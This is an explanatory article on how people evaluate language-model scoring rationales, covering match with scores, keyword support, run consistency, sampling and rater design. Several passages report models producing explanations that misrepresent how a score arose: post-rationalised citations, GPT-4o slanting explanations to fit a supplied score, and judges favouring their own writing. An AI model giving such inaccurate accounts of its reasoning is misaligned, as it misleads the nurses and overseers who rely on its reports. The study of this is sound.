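# Human evaluation of language-model rationales: match with the score, support from keywords and consistency across runs

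## What a rater can judge in a score, an explanation and its keywords

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage word by word. People increasingly use these models to rate material such as essays, interviews or other models' answers. They ask the model for a score, a short explanation (or rationale) that justifies the score, and keywords from the material that serve as evidence. In a human evaluation of rationales, people rate these outputs on set questions, such as whether the explanation fits the score. This is part of explainability research, which studies how to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to the people who rely on it.

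In essay marking, *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compares models' scores with human scores on stories that pupils in grades 6 to 8 wrote for a state assessment in the southeastern United States. Two trained human raters gave identical scores on the 0-to-4 scale about 91% of the time. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) also compares the reasons that models and human raters write for their scores. In health screening, *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) has three open models estimate anxiety and depression from a minute or two of recorded speech. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the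 World Trade Center attacks to estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Developers also have models grade other models' answers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as widespread in benchmark scoring, content moderation and reward modelling, where the grade becomes a training signal.

### An example record

Health screening is a convenient example because the score has a published meaning. Loweimi and colleagues used the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire whose anxiety part is scored from 0 to 21, where 0 to 7 is normal, 8 to 10 is borderline and 11 or more is clinical. The invented record below has the same parts as the outputs in their study, plus a written explanation. The parts are shown in the order the model wrote them.

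| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Spoken account | "I'm all right, mostly. I walk in the mornings and ring my sister after lunch. Evenings are harder. I watch the news and then I can't switch off, I lie there worrying about my son, because he drives a bus and he's with people all day. It's, erm, it's not every night. Three nights last week I slept badly. And my chest gets tight if the phone rings late. But I've got the garden, that settles me. I'm not worried about money, thank goodness. So we're getting on with it." |
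| Anxiety score | 9 (scale 0 to 21) |
| Explanation | The speaker describes evening worry about a son, poor sleep and a tight chest, which together go beyond ordinary concern. The trouble does not come every night and the garden brings relief, so the anxiety is mild rather than severe. |
| Keywords | "can't switch off"; "worrying about my son"; "slept badly"; "chest gets tight"; "not every night" |

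A rater can judge the score-explanation match, which is whether the explanation justifies a 9 rather than a clearly higher or lower number. A rater can also judge keyword support, which is whether each keyword, read in its context, is evidence for what the explanation claims. Given the outputs of several runs on the same account, a rater can judge run consistency, which is how far the score, the explanation and the keywords stay the same. Small changes to the record show that any one of these can fail while the others hold.

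If the score were 17 and nothing else changed, the keywords would still support the two-sentence explanation, and the model might return the same output on every run. But the score would not match the explanation, because 17 is well inside the clinical range and the explanation calls the anxiety mild. A score of 8 or 10 could still match. Two sentences can't identify an exact score on a 22-point scale, so the question is about clearly higher or lower scores.

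If the score is 9 again and the keyword is "worried about money" instead of "worrying about my son", the keyword is grounded, because those three words occur in the account and a text search would find them. But the speaker is denying the worry, so the keyword supports nothing, even though the score still fits the explanation and every run may cite the same phrase. A keyword can also be ungrounded, when the model cites something the speaker never said. Loweimi and colleagues found that one of their models often listed clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of words from the transcript.

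Finally, suppose a second run on the same account returns a 4. Its explanation cites a daily routine, contact with family and a worry with an understandable cause, and places the speaker in the normal range. Its keywords are "all right, mostly", "ring my sister", "not every night", "settles me" and "getting on with it". Each output is internally consistent, so a rater would have to see both to notice that they disagree. This case is realistic. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 models rated the same responses ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the model's own most frequent score.

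### Match, plausibility and process faithfulness

All these judgements are about the text rather than the model. Match relates the explanation to the written score. The literature has two further terms. Plausibility is how convincing a human reader finds an explanation, given the reader's own beliefs. Process faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects the computation that actually caused the model's score, which the reader cannot see.

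An explanation can match its score without being convincing or describing how the model reached that score. "The speaker hesitates and mentions the telephone, which suggests mild anxiety" matches a 9 about as well as the original explanation does, though few clinicians would find it convincing. It could still describe the model more accurately. "Erm" dominated the anxiety keywords of Phi-4, one of the models that Loweimi and colleagues tested, and they think the model gave it too much weight, since hesitation in older speakers is linked to arousal more than to anxiety. The original explanation would read just as well if the model produced a 9 for nearly every account of this length.

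*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines plausibility as sounding right, whether or not the content is true. It finds plausibility among the strongest predictors of which answers people prefer, along with correctness and completeness. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters favoured explanations whose statements about the user's preferences and the recommender's workings could not have been true.

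The usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They trace the term "faithful interpretability" to 1985 and object that many authors conflated the two properties, often without naming either. In their example of the harm, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, that may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

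Jacovi and Goldberg say that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People want an explanation because they do not know how the model works, so they cannot check the explanation against that knowledge. They can only compare it with their own idea of how the task should be done, and that comparison measures plausibility. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out tests that use human-provided correct answers, which bring in people's views of what the model should have done.

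They are equally wary of judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions without learning anything true about how the model works.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a case that applies directly to keywords. A model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed. They call the second process post-rationalisation, and their experiments suggest it is common. The output is identical either way, so a rater can't tell from reading it which process produced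 it.

The argument applies most strongly to favourable ratings, because an explanation that fits its score may still not describe how the model produced that score. An unfavourable rating can give some information about the process. For example, a score of 17 with an explanation that uses the word "mild" suggests that the explanation is at best an incomplete account of how the score arose.

Human ratings don't capture process faithfulness, which is itself not well defined. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) calls the requirement "vague and incomplete" and describes a gap between what caused a model's decision and the human-like reasons that people read into an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted measures can rank the same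 two explanations in opposite orders. Two such measures, both reasonable for a list of keywords, test whether the selected words alone are enough to preserve the model's prediction and whether deleting them weakens it.

Match and support are worth rating because users act on what they read. A nurse who finds "mild rather than severe" beside a score of 17 cannot tell whether the speaker needs an appointment, and an unsupported keyword such as "worried about money" may lead her to raise the wrong subject. These are defects whatever happened inside the model, and a careful reader can find them. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that performance with real users matters for the usefulness of explanations. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as complementary. It also reports a fact-checking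 study in which users generally regarded the underlying evidence as the most reliable source, which is a good reason to check whether keywords can be traced to real evidence.

The reply is limited because, as Sun also notes, a readable explanation that misrepresents the model can give users unwarranted confidence. So evaluators need to report high ratings for match and support as findings about the text. The framework that Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose in *PIFU* takes plausibility from the ratings of twelve clinicians and computes faithfulness separately, without human ratings, from the weight of each input feature in the model's output.

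### What studies mean by "faithfulness"

The definitions and measures in published work are much less clear-cut than these. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) measures whether explanations stay reliable and rooted in their context, partly by checking whether an explanation contains the answers to questions that a model generated from that same explanation. *Averaging Bias* (2026) finds that human labels for whether a whole response is faithful behave like an average over its sentences, so a mostly sound response can pass despite a real error.

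| Work | What "faithfulness" covers | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Loweimi and colleagues | Keywords occur in the transcript and recur across runs and models | Groundedness, run consistency |
| Kaliosis and colleagues | Each claim rests on the patient's words, and the inference from them is correct | Support from the text |
| *Averaging Bias* | Every sentence of a response holds up against the source | Support from the text |
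| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour | A test of process faithfulness |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | The explanation reflects the reasoning behind the prediction | Process faithfulness |
| Wallat and colleagues | The cited document supports the statement and helped to cause it | Support and process faithfulness together |
| Li and colleagues | Support from the model's computation or from the evidence provided | Either one |

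How a study defines faithfulness affects what its results mean. Under that heading, Kaliosis and colleagues had three graduate students check 359 claims from the model's reasoning on 50 transcripts. By majority vote, the students judged 95.3% of the claims to be supported by what the patient had said. A reader using Jacovi and Goldberg's definition would conclude that those claims produced the severity scores. Kaliosis and colleagues offer no evidence for that, and they state that they do not address how the models arrive at their predictions.

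### Whether the score or the explanation comes first

A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. If the model scores an account x before explaining it, it draws the score y from p(y | x) and then the explanation z from p(z | x, y). The explanation cannot have influenced the score, but the score can shape the explanation. If the explanation comes first, the model draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the explanation can influence the score but does not necessarily do so. Sun calls these two arrangements predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Some models also generate a long stretch of reasoning before any visible answer, so the visible order may not show everything that influenced the score. Kaliosis and colleagues counted between about 450 and 2,200 reasoning tokens (words or word fragments) per response for OpenAI's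 o3-mini, depending on the setting.

The order in which a model writes its score and its reasons can change the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 gave a set of dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. Such similar reasons can hardly match both scores equally well.

Studies have not settled whether a score and its explanation match better when the model gives the score first or the explanation first. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), which measured correlation with human ratings, found neither order significantly better. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that scores and reasons agreed consistently when the analysis came first, but not always when the rating came first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream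 Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with two newer models that judged whether answers met set criteria. In seven of eight settings, the verdict and explanation agreed better when the verdict came first. This result may not carry over to a 0-to-21 scale, because the verdicts were true-or-false and another model, not human raters, decided whether they agreed with the explanations.

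If it does carry over, a model that has already written "9" only has to justify a 9, so we should expect its explanation to match the score well. Evaluators should therefore report whether the score or the explanation came first, along with the match ratings.

### Why a well-explained score can still be wrong

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure. A repeatable score can still be invalid, like the readings of a scale that always shows two kilos too much. Checking validity requires information from outside the record. Kaliosis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with an accepted measure of the same thing, discriminant validity is a weaker relation to things the score should not be measuring, and criterion validity is a relation to real-world outcomes. Among 705 of their participants, the model's PTSD estimates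 had a correlation of 0.63 with the patients' own questionnaire scores and 0.38 with general negative feeling, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Estimates from GPT-5 also had a correlation of 0.27 with spending on mental healthcare about a year later.

The obvious outside measure for the example record is the anxiety questionnaire that the speaker filled in on the same day. If the questionnaire gives 15, the score of 9 is badly off, even though the explanation fits it, all five keywords support the explanation, and a hundred runs might produce the same score. Loweimi and colleagues found highly repeatable scores that tracked the questionnaire only moderately.

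School mathematics has a firmer standard of correctness. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to mark 224 real exam answers, checking each student's steps against the marking scheme before giving a score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert mark exactly on 38% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26%. A second human marker, given a sample of 50, matched it exactly on 82% and was never off by two points or more. Newer models may do better. Among Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors, the most common problem was misjudging how serious a mistake was, often with partial credit for reasoning that was not in the student's work. An explanation that includes such credit can still match its score, so a rater who checks only the match will miss the error.

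## Choosing the outputs to rate and the raters

A model can score thousands of accounts in a day, but people can rate only a small share of the explanations, so the evaluator has to choose which outputs to rate, how many, and who will rate them. Poor choices can give a misleading picture of how good the explanations are.

### Sampling across the score range

Suppose a model has scored 2,000 spoken accounts on the 0-to-21 anxiety scale and put 70% in the normal range, 20% in the borderline range and 10% in the clinical range. A simple random sample of 150 would contain about 15 clinical scores, which is too few to judge how well the model explains them. Clinical scores are also the most likely to lead to an appointment. Borderline scores need extra attention too, because an error of a point or two can move the speaker into a different range.

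The evaluator can instead draw 50 outputs at random from each range. If very high scores are rare, they can form a fourth group. The table gives invented results for three groups.

| Score range | Share of all outputs | Outputs rated | Mismatches found | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 70% | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 8 to 10 | 20% | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 11 to 21 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The raters found 20 mismatches in 150 outputs, or 13%. This overstates the rate for the full set, because the sample has a much larger share of borderline and clinical scores. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all outputs gives 0.70 × 4% + 0.20 × 16% + 0.10 × 20% = 8%. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, against 4.3 for a simple random sample of the same size. The small increase is worth accepting to have 50 clinical scores instead of 15.

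A sample can be spread over other features as well as scores. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. For human rating they picked 60 interpretations, 12 from each model, and varied the speaker, the length of the remark and whether the sentence was complete. Because they chose the sample for variety and not at random, its average ratings do not estimate the average for all 712 remarks.

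Good writing can also mislead raters. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to commonsense questions. Well-written explanations tend to do well on every other criterion too, so the researchers included 500 that a model had rewritten for fluency alone, which made fluency a less reliable sign of quality.

The evaluator should also keep several runs of every sampled account, with the score, explanation, keywords and model settings for each. Checking consistency across runs requires this data, and the provider may change or withdraw the model before more can be collected.

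### How many outputs to rate

Suppose the evaluator expects a mismatch rate p of about 10% and wants to estimate it to within d = 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of outputs is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d². This gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 outputs.

The number of outputs to rate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Estimating a mismatch rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 outputs. If the true rate is nearer 20%, the same margin takes about 246. Halving the margin to 2.5 points at a 10% rate takes about 553. The evaluator needs about 200 outputs from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mismatch rates of 10% and 20%. If the raters find no mismatches in 138 outputs, the true rate could still be about 2%.

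The formula is valid only if the outputs are independent, and several explanations of the same account are not independent. If an account is ambiguous, for example, the model may justify its score poorly on every run. With m runs per account and a correlation of ρ between their ratings, N explanations carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three runs of 46 accounts produce 138 explanations, but if ρ is 0.5, these carry only as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to about 7. To estimate the mismatch rate, it is better to rate one randomly chosen run from each of 138 accounts.

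Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan therefore calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole articles, each with all its summaries. The same method works for accounts with several runs. Narayanan also warns that all 16 summaries of an article share its identifier, so a program that uses it to tell summaries apart will silently reduce 1,600 items to 100. Each output needs its own identifier as well as the account's.

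Adding raters does not make up for rating too few outputs. Three ratings of each of 50 explanations give a more reliable judgement of those 50, but they do not show how other explanations would be rated.

### What the raters see

Raters should not know which model wrote an explanation, since a model's reputation can bias their judgement. That means removing model names, version numbers and any standard phrase or layout that identifies the model. Each rater should also get the outputs in a different random order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones.

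Raters can still recognise the source of an explanation by its style. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (explainable AI), Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared explanations from a language model with fixed template text. They randomised the order, but the template text was sometimes technical and less polished, so raters could probably tell the two apart.

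Whether raters should see the account depends on what they are judging. To judge whether the explanation matches the score, they need the explanation, the score and the meaning of the score ranges. It is better not to show them the account, because a rater who has read it may decide on a 14 and then reject a 9 that the explanation justifies, which would be a judgement about the score's validity. To judge keyword support, raters need the account so that they can read each keyword in context.

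One form can collect both judgements by showing raters the explanation and score first, then the account and keywords, without letting them go back. If raters will also guess the score from the explanation, they must do so before the score appears. No rater should judge the match for two runs of the same account, because the first judgement may influence the second.

Feustel and colleagues told their raters to count any information that was not in the supplied material as incorrect, however plausible. That rule works for invented facts but is too strict for an explanation of an anxiety score, which has to draw conclusions that the speaker never states. The instructions to raters should distinguish added facts from inferences.

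A short trial of the form is also worthwhile. In the same study, some graphs did not display and the form lost some ratings. Only three of nine experts and four of eleven laypeople completed all 20 dialogues, and Feustel and colleagues had to bring in more raters to supply the missing ratings.

### Planted mismatches

High match ratings may mean that the explanations are good or that the raters are not reading carefully. To find out which, the evaluator can add planted mismatches, which are outputs given a deliberately wrong score. Changing the example record's score from 9 to 17 would work well, but a reasonable rater might accept an 11. Some planted scores should be too high and others too low, and the evaluator should exclude them all from the final mismatch rate.

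If a rater misses four of ten planted mismatches, the detection rate is 60%, but with so few items the 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%. A rater who normally catches 90% of such errors would miss four or more about 1% of the time, so this rater's usual rate is probably lower. A rater who normally catches 80% would miss that many 12% of the time. Four misses are a good reason to look into the rater's work, but not enough to dismiss the rater. The evaluator should check whether other raters missed the same four items. If they did, the items or the instructions may be at fault. Otherwise the rater needs more training, and someone else should rate that batch again.

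The mismatches a rater misses also affect the result. Let q be the share of real outputs that the rater flags as mismatches, s the share of true mismatches that the rater catches, and f the share of sound outputs that the rater flags. The true mismatch rate is then p = (q − f) / (s − f). If the rater flags 9% of outputs, catches 60% of mismatches and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 15%. If the rater also flags 2% of sound outputs, the true rate is about 12%. If the rater flags 9% of sound outputs, there may be no real mismatches. The 60% catch rate is probably too high, because planted errors are usually more obvious than natural ones.

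The evaluator needs some outputs that careful readers have confirmed to be sound, as well as outputs with planted mismatches. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, reports that one rater marked every item as containing an unsupported claim. That rater would have passed any test made up only of planted errors.

Researchers also need to be certain that the planted errors are errors. Shin tested whether people and models could spot unfaithful reasoning in 15 items. The people spotted none, and the six models spotted an average of six. But Shin counted the items as unfaithful because a theory predicted they would be, so the people may have been right about some of them.

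### Expert and lay raters

Feustel and colleagues had nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rate a model's explanations and template text for loan decisions and diabetes risk on a five-point scale. The experts rated the model's explanations as less accurate than the template text, with an average of 3.82 against 4.54. The laypeople rated the model's explanations as more accurate, with an average of 3.79 against 3.59. Both groups thought the model's explanations were more coherent, plausible and useful.

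The evidence that fluent writing fools laypeople is weak. The lay raters' difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.42). When the explanations covered which inputs mattered most, the model sometimes misread the direction of a chart. Lay raters gave the model a lower average than the template on these explanations, 3.29 against 3.91. Experts did too, by a much wider margin, 2.35 against 4.55. So the laypeople may have noticed the same problem less clearly.

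The experts' result has weaknesses too. Agreement on accuracy was close to zero within both groups, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each. Their significance test treated about 125 expert ratings of each kind of text as independent, although they all came from a small group of people rating the same 20 dialogues. The experts were specialists in AI, not in lending or diabetes.

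Narayanan gives stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries, and the two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But only the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries. Narayanan can't say why the groups differed, partly because the experts rated in two rounds and the crowdworkers in one. Still, the result shows that raters can agree with each other without measuring what the evaluator intended.

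Raters don't need clinical training to spot the planted 17 in the anxiety record if the form shows the score ranges. It takes clinical knowledge to judge whether a tight chest when the phone rings late is evidence of anxiety. Lay raters could therefore judge the match with the score, while clinicians judge the support from keywords. If nurses will use the outputs, some of the raters should be nurses. It also helps to have lay raters and clinicians rate a shared set of, say, 30 outputs and to report each group's ratings separately so they can be compared. Narayanan examined 13 published resources for checking model judges and found that few allow such a comparison.

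### Training and calibration

Studies prepare their raters in different ways. Brassard and colleagues gave crowdworkers a qualification test and ran trial rounds with those who passed. They used the trials to find and fix unclear points in the guidelines before choosing a final pool of 28 people. *Rule2Text* (2025) used raters who already knew formal logic and trained them on the data's notation and the rating criteria. Feustel and colleagues gave raters a page of worked examples that they could consult throughout the study.

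In a calibration round, all raters judge the same small set of outputs alone and then discuss where they differed. The evaluator revises the guidelines and repeats the exercise with new outputs until the raters find no more problems with the wording. The results should exclude outputs from these rounds, since the raters have already discussed them. In the main study, raters should work alone.

Discussion can make agreement look better than it is. In the summary ratings that Narayanan used, the experts' agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Some experts probably corrected real mistakes, and some may have just moved their scores towards their colleagues'. The higher figure therefore can't be used to predict how well a new rater, working alone, would agree with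 them.

Shin raises a more basic doubt about whether ratings of faithfulness are stable enough to serve as a standard at all. Of the eleven participants, ten rated 30 items based on Wikipedia in Korean, three rated 200 items based on scientific abstracts in English, and two did both. Agreement on a five-point faithfulness scale was close to zero in both groups. The three people who rated the English items all gave the same rating to only 4.5% of them. For the two people who rated both sets, average ratings differed between the sets by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

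These shifts are weak evidence of unstable judgement. They come from only two raters, and the language, the subject and the items all changed at once, so the explanations may have been better in one set. These two were also the harshest and the most lenient of the ten raters in the Korean set, with averages of 1.97 and 4.68. Judging by Shin's figures, both moved towards the middle in English, to about 2.8 and 3.3. Extreme raters often do that the second time by chance alone. A better test would have the same people rate the same items again after a few weeks.

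The low agreement is harder to dismiss, at least for the 200 English items. But Shin notes that the raters had no specialised training, and leaves open whether training or a more detailed rubric would help. The study therefore gives more reason to distrust uncalibrated ratings than to think that calibration fails. When the three English raters answered yes or no to whether an item contained an unsupported claim, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, compared with near zero on the five-point scale. The narrower question seems to have helped the same raters agree about the same items.

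### When a language model can serve as an extra rater

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Brassard and colleagues tested in 2024 whether language models such as GPT-4o could stand in for a missing rater. Five people had rated each of the 3,500 explanations, and their majority vote served as the standard. The researchers measured how closely the votes of smaller groups of these raters matched the standard, with and without a model's vote.

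Adding a model to one or two people raised the correlation with the standard by 0.016 and 0.019 respectively. With three people it lowered the correlation a little, and with four it made almost no difference. A third person helped much more than a model did, since three people reached 0.89 while two people and a model reached 0.83. The gains from the model were very small, though the comparison somewhat favours people because their votes were part of the standard and the model's were not.

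In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a third rater alongside two experts. The model checked whether an explanation had certain parts and qualities. It did not give the final verdict of good or bad, because models tend to favour their own writing and GPT-4o had written some of the explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also found that models tended to put explanations in one particular category, which could make their agreement with the experts look better than it was.

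The 2026 study by Han and colleagues, which used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge, shows a different problem. One interviewer had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added something the speaker had not stated. The judge also made the opposite mistake. It gave full marks to a claim that a speaker had described extensive experience as an educator, which people rated 2.22, when the speaker had said little more than "for math teacher".

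Han and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreement was large, so the cases do not show how often such disagreement happens. They also compared the judge's faithfulness rating with people's average rating over three criteria. The pattern still matters for explanations of anxiety scores, which depend on inferences from what people say. A judge like this could reject "evening worry about a son" as a reason for the score if the speaker had only hinted at the worry.

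Tests with newer models give mixed results, and the kind of task seems to make a large difference. Models do well on narrow questions with clear answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a response. A clinician checked its work and found that at least 95% of what it reported was correct and that it caught at least 96% of what it should have. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a model gave yes-or-no labels to 150 pieces of text, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the texts came in groups of six, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

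Broader judgements of quality are harder for models to make. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* compared 14 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, with 216 people. The models ranked explanations in a moderately similar order to people but gave them quite different ratings. Such a model might help choose the better of two prompts, but not estimate the share of explanations people would find acceptable. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, found that people and a model judge sometimes disagreed about pairs of explanations. In *RAVEL* (2026), a model's preferences matched those of trained raters best when it had a high-quality reference text, which evaluators of explanations seldom have.

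Most of these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But even a stronger judge may agree with one group of human raters and not another. When Narayanan tried increasingly large judges from one model family, their correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

A model can reasonably serve as an extra rater if the question is narrow and the evaluator has compared its answers with those of the intended raters on the same outputs. It should also pass the same test with planted mismatches and sound outputs, and ideally come from a different developer than the model that wrote the explanations. Its ratings should go in a separate column because its bias affects every item in the same way, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out.

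A model is often more useful for deciding which outputs people should read. Suppose it checks all 2,000 anxiety outputs and flags 200 as possible mismatches. People then rate a random 100 of the flagged outputs and a random 100 of the rest, and find 40 mismatches in the first group and 4 in the second. That implies about 80 mismatches among the 200 flagged outputs and 72 among the other 1,800, for an overall rate of 7.6%. If people had read only the flagged outputs, they would have missed nearly half of the mismatches.

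## Does the explanation match the score?

Evaluators can check whether an explanation matches its score in two ways. In a direct match rating, raters see the score and the explanation together and judge whether the explanation justifies the score. In score-blind reconstruction, raters see only the explanation and estimate the score from it. A direct rating is quicker, but raters may accept a score because it is in front of them. Reconstruction takes more effort, but it also shows how large a mismatch is and in which direction.

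### Rating the match with the score in view

In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used direct ratings while building a program that scores image captions and explains each score. To train it, they took captions that people had already scored from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4o write an explanation for each, covering the caption's fluency, relevance to the image and level of detail. Four native English speakers then rated 100 of the explanations, drawn at random in equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top of the score range.

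The raters answered "How logically consistent is the explanation with the score?" They were instructed to consider only the text and the number and to ignore the image, which keeps the match separate from whether the score is right. On the four-point scale, 1 meant that the explanation contradicted the score, 2 that there were noticeable mismatches or gaps in logic, 3 that there were minor inconsistencies, and 4 that the connection was beyond doubt.

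The average rating for how well the explanation matched the score was 3.72, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Those two figures imply that about three quarters of the 400 ratings were 4s and no more than about 4% were 1s or 2s. The same raters gave the explanations an average of 3.84 for factual accuracy and 3.72 for how informative they were.

The result for consistency is stronger than it looks, because GPT-4o could not tailor its explanations to scores it had not seen. In an early trial, Kim and colleagues supplied the score, and GPT-4o often slanted the explanation to suit it. If a caption had a low score, for example, the model criticised its fluency, relevance and detail, even when some of these were good. A slanted explanation could do very well on a match rating, since every comment in it agrees with the score. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the explanation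 is true.

In a second test, the same four people compared EXPERT with an earlier program, FLEUR, and with the original model that EXPERT was trained from. This time each program explained its own scores for the same 100 captions. EXPERT had the highest average ratings for consistency, accuracy and informativeness, by statistically significant margins. Raters could probably tell EXPERT's explanations from FLEUR's, because EXPERT's have three labelled parts and FLEUR's are single paragraphs. But the original model used the same three-part template and was rated no higher than FLEUR, which suggests that the layout alone does not explain EXPERT's higher ratings.

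Kim and colleagues also looked at the explanations rated 2 or lower on any question. In about 35% of these cases, the program had marked a caption down too heavily for lacking detail and then failed to justify the low score. A poor rating can therefore reflect a bad score as well as a bad explanation.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), used Reddit posts about COVID-19. Two trained students and several models rated how each writer saw the situation on a scale from 1 to 9, such as how far the writer blamed circumstances beyond anyone's control, and explained each rating. Crowdworkers who did not know who or what had written an explanation then answered yes or no to the question "Does the rationale justify the selected scale?" They judged 108 explanations by the students and 65 by each of three models,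 with two workers for each explanation. They also judged whether the explanation was true to the post, with half a mark for a minor error.

| Source of the explanation | Justifies the rating | True to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The workers' chance-corrected agreement on the first question was 0.576. Alpaca-7B's results again show that an explanation can match its score but misreport the text.

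Two features of the design probably raised the figures for justification. The instructions told workers that each rating was "verified to be correct", which discourages them from looking for a mismatch. Zhan and colleagues also included only cases in which all three models had come within one point of a student's rating, because they thought an explanation was worth judging only if the rating it explained was sound. But across all of Alpaca-7B's ratings, the correlation with the students' ratings was 0.08, so the 0.82 describes a small and favourable part of its work. Evaluators of anxiety scores need to include wrong scores too, because a nurse will see them.

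A yes-or-no question also treats a thin explanation the same as a full one. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a second question. Crowdworkers read explanations of answers to 230 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and said whether each explanation justified the answer. Those who said yes then rated how much new information it added: none, little, some or enough, scored from 0 to 3. If at least two of the three workers judging an explanation said no, it scored -1.

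The second question identifies what Chen and colleagues call vacuous explanations, which only restate the question and answer as a statement. For example, a model might answer "refrigerator" when asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, then explain that "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." That explanation is consistent with the answer but gives no reason for it.

The workers gave lower ratings when a model wrote its explanation before its answer than when it answered first. This adds some human evidence on which order produces a better match, a question that is still unsettled. But the difference may be due to how Chen and colleagues set up the explanation-first setting. They made the model choose the most likely of the listed answers instead of writing its own, and they expected this to weaken the match.

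In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers the same two questions about explanations for 229 true-or-false questions. On the scale from -1 to 3, GPT-4's explanations averaged 2.69, GPT-3.5's 2.32, Llama 2 7B's 1.16 and Flan-T5 Large's 0.39. These models are long out of date, but the scoring has a weakness that still matters. An average of 1.16 could mean that nearly every explanation supported its answer but added little, or that 54% were fully informative and 46% did not support the answer at all. Evaluators should separately report the share of explanations that support the answer and how informative those explanations are.

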